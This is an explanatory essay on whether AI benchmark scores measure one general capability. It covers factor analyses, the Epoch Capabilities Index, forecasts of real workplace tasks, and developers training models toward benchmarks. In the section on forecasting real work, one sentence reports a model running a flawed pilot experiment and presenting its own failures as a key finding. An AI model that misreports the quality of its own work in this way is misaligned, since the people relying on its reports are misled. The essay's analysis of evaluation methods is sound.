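Most analyses of benchmark scores find a large common factor. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and no other component was larger than random data would produce. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer's figure was 90%, from 19 models and five tests. In people, a common factor usually explains 40% to 60%.

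Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half, from a broader set of benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a loading of 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The highest loading is 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. SWE-bench results therefore move with the general trend, though somewhat less than science results do. Many models had not taken some of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models.

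*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) used MMMU as one of nine general tests to compare with 12 benchmarks of physical and spatial understanding. General capability accounted for about half of the agreement among the 12. A model's score on a test of reading documents predicted its standing on the physical tests about as well as those tests predicted one another. A good result on one picture-based test therefore partly reflects general capability, and only partly reflects skill specific to that kind of picture.

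The number of factors found depends on which tests and models are analysed. *ADELE technical blog* reports that one study in 2023 found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 open models. One of the best-fitting structures had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-back answers with an accuracy of 0.95 (where 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. So each benchmark also seems to measure something of its own, but the data can't show whether that is a useful skill or a quirk of the test.

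### Why scores rise together

Scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests don't measure a shared ability. For example, three hypothetical models from 2023 score 20, 25 and 30 on a coding test, and 30, 25 and 20 on a picture test. Three models from 2026 score 80, 85 and 90 on the first and 90, 85 and 80 on the second. Within each year, the model with the highest coding score has the lowest picture score, but the correlation across all six models is 0.96 because scores on both tests rose between 2023 and 2026.

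Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). These correlations are weaker evidence of broad ability than they seem, because some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart. One covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the same order.

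Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing each period separately. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. If that drop is real, models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish it. Scores from four models can have at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random.

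Model size has an effect similar to that of release date. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. It isn't obvious that an evaluator should correct for size, because bigger models may really be better at most things, and the correction would then remove part of the ability being measured. Many of the 4,000 models in the study were also modified copies of a few originals, so there were far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

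Tests can also share faults. If incomplete patches pass on two coding benchmarks, a model that writes them will have an advantage on both, and good guessing will raise a model's scores on any two multiple-choice exams. Similar results on both tests would then be weak evidence of how the model does on work where incomplete patches fail or guessing doesn't help.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. In the deep world, but not the contingent one, a rise in SWE-bench scores is a reason to expect better results on a task nobody has trained for.

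Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which gives positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks and negative weight to two vision tests and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that its work on them didn't fully carry over to mathematics or vision. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

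### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a single number for each model. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models and benchmarks on one scale so that models could be compared even if they had taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

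C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Models with an ECI far above a benchmark's difficulty are all expected to score close to 100%, which is why SWE-bench Verified no longer helps much in estimating the ECI of the leading models.

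The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the index is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. But Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks, so this mostly shows that one number summarises the existing results well. A harder test is whether the index can forecast results that were not used to calculate it. The formula predicts that two models with the same ECI will have the same expected score on any given task.

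Epoch AI's subject indices can rank models differently from its overall index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing between the two for coding by overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

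### Forecasting real work

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports how models performed on tasks from its staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The researchers graded the models against the standards they apply to employees, using a list of criteria for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, roughly as their similar index scores would predict.

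The next round had a different result. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, compared with 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. By Epoch AI's formula, that gap corresponds to about 11 ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or about 4 on one with ARC-AGI's, and either would be a large difference between two leading models.

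The 17-point gap between the two models could partly be chance. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If November's had about as many, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 6 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the result. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 9 points and the result would be borderline. The tasks are also Epoch AI's own, and another employer might value different things.

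None of the six models in the November test, including the two that lead the index, met the employee standard on any task. However, Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If evaluators remove the tasks that models can do, the models will always look incapable on the rest. Hong also found that two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

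The kinds of mistakes the models made are more informative. In October the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, models tended to stick with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. SWE-bench and MMMU rarely test whether a model can make these judgements, revise a first attempt or pick out the main findings.

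Models with similar scores on the index also perform differently on other tests of office work. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on the index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. On a set of spreadsheet problems in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Argon scored 38.3%, Opus 5.5 30.3%, Fable 5.1 23.1% and GPT-6 Astra 22.9%. Surge AI isn't a neutral source, because it sells data to AI developers and ran this test itself.

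These tests don't give a single better ranking either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they considered it bad at software engineering. On Epoch AI's tasks, it came well behind Fable 5.2. Both results can be right for their own tasks, in which case an employer in a different field can't learn much from either about which model to choose.

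Benchmark scores can share a large common factor and still forecast other results poorly. The factor is large mainly because the weakest and best models differ so much. The few models at the top differ much less, and their remaining differences depend more on each model's particular strengths. The full title of *One Capability or Many?* states that structural tests of validity, which look at how scores correlate, and predictive tests, which look at what scores forecast, give conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

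### Rankings and success rates

A benchmark can rank models correctly without showing how often they will succeed, as with ImageNet. The three models below were tested on two coding benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest 50 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% | 8.3% |
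| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The SWE-bench Pro figures are from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The FrontierCode figures are from Anthropic, as reported in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results for the Remote Labor Index, whose projects include architecture, video, 3D design and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

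All three tests put the models in the same order. This is modest evidence of something broader than skill at fixing code, because most freelance projects in architecture or video have little in common with a bug report. Two unrelated tests would still rank three models identically one time in six. The 2-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only about five of the index's 240 projects.

Even the relative gaps are similar. Fable 5's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 2.9 times GPT-5.5's on SWE-bench Pro and 2.8 times on the freelance projects. With so few models, the close match is probably partly luck, but Epoch AI's formula would predict it for two tests with similar slopes and very different difficulties.

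The success rates themselves were far apart. A client who saw 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and expected a model to finish four in five freelance projects would have been wrong about most of them. To forecast the success rate, the client would need to know how hard the new work is compared with the benchmark, which means trying some models on it first. After that, the benchmark can help forecast how other models will do.

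Results on private code are similar. Four models have scores on both the public and the commercial tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and five of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both sets. In the sixth pair, GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by 0.4 points on public code but trailed it by 2.9 on private code. But four of the five matching pairs compare a 2025 model with a much stronger 2026 one, and almost any coding test would have ordered them the same way. That leaves only two pairs to show whether SWE-bench Pro can rank models of similar strength on private code, and only one of them kept its order.

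There is even less evidence for MMMU. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5 by 2 points on MMMU-Pro but trailed it on MMGist's perception, medical and visual logic questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led both on all of these tests. Among these three models, a lead of several points carried over to other image tests, but a small one didn't. These tests are all benchmarks, so the results don't show whether MMMU rankings predict performance on practical work such as reading scans.

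### Training aimed at a benchmark

A benchmark score predicts results on other tasks only if whatever raised the score also helps with those tasks. Developers can make the score less predictive without leaking any answers. They might train a model on thousands of GitHub issues with tests attached, or on many exam questions with pictures. The model learns a real skill, but its score on SWE-bench or MMMU rises more than its ability at other work.

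Epoch AI's formula shows how much this could distort a forecast. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73%. Suppose targeted training raises that score to 90% and changes nothing else. A forecaster who inferred the model's capability from the new score would place it 12 points too high on the capability scale. They would then predict a score of 55% on a second benchmark with the same slope, where the model would actually score 27%.

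An index based on dozens of benchmarks is less sensitive to one inflated score, but it offers no protection if developers target most of those benchmarks. Rankings could also be right even when forecasts of success are wrong. If every company trains equally hard for SWE-bench, all the scores will be too high, but the order may still be right. If only one company does, its model will rank higher than it should.

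Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark, and compare this to teaching a high-school student for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Krakauer lists this practice among the ways benchmark scores differ from human test scores, since labs know the tests in advance and optimise for them. Neither measures how much it has raised scores.

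Hardy and colleagues found that some choices in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, which a general improvement wouldn't do. They also found that the submitter's identity explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. This could reflect differences in tuning practice, but also in data or documentation. The study used open models on a text-only leaderboard, so it doesn't show what the leading companies do or how much training for SWE-bench or MMMU has raised anyone's score.

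Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training data, including simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks from particular industries. Among the leading companies, this spending is the clearest sign that general improvement isn't enough, because they would have less reason to invest this way if it were. But training in many such environments might also make a model better at tasks outside them, and the spending alone doesn't show whether it does.

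Epoch AI suggests running models on an unusual benchmark that none of them was trained for, to see whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, so a collection of well-known surprising results would exaggerate how often the general factor fails to predict scores. An evaluator could avoid this bias by choosing the tasks and publishing forecasts of the scores before running any models.
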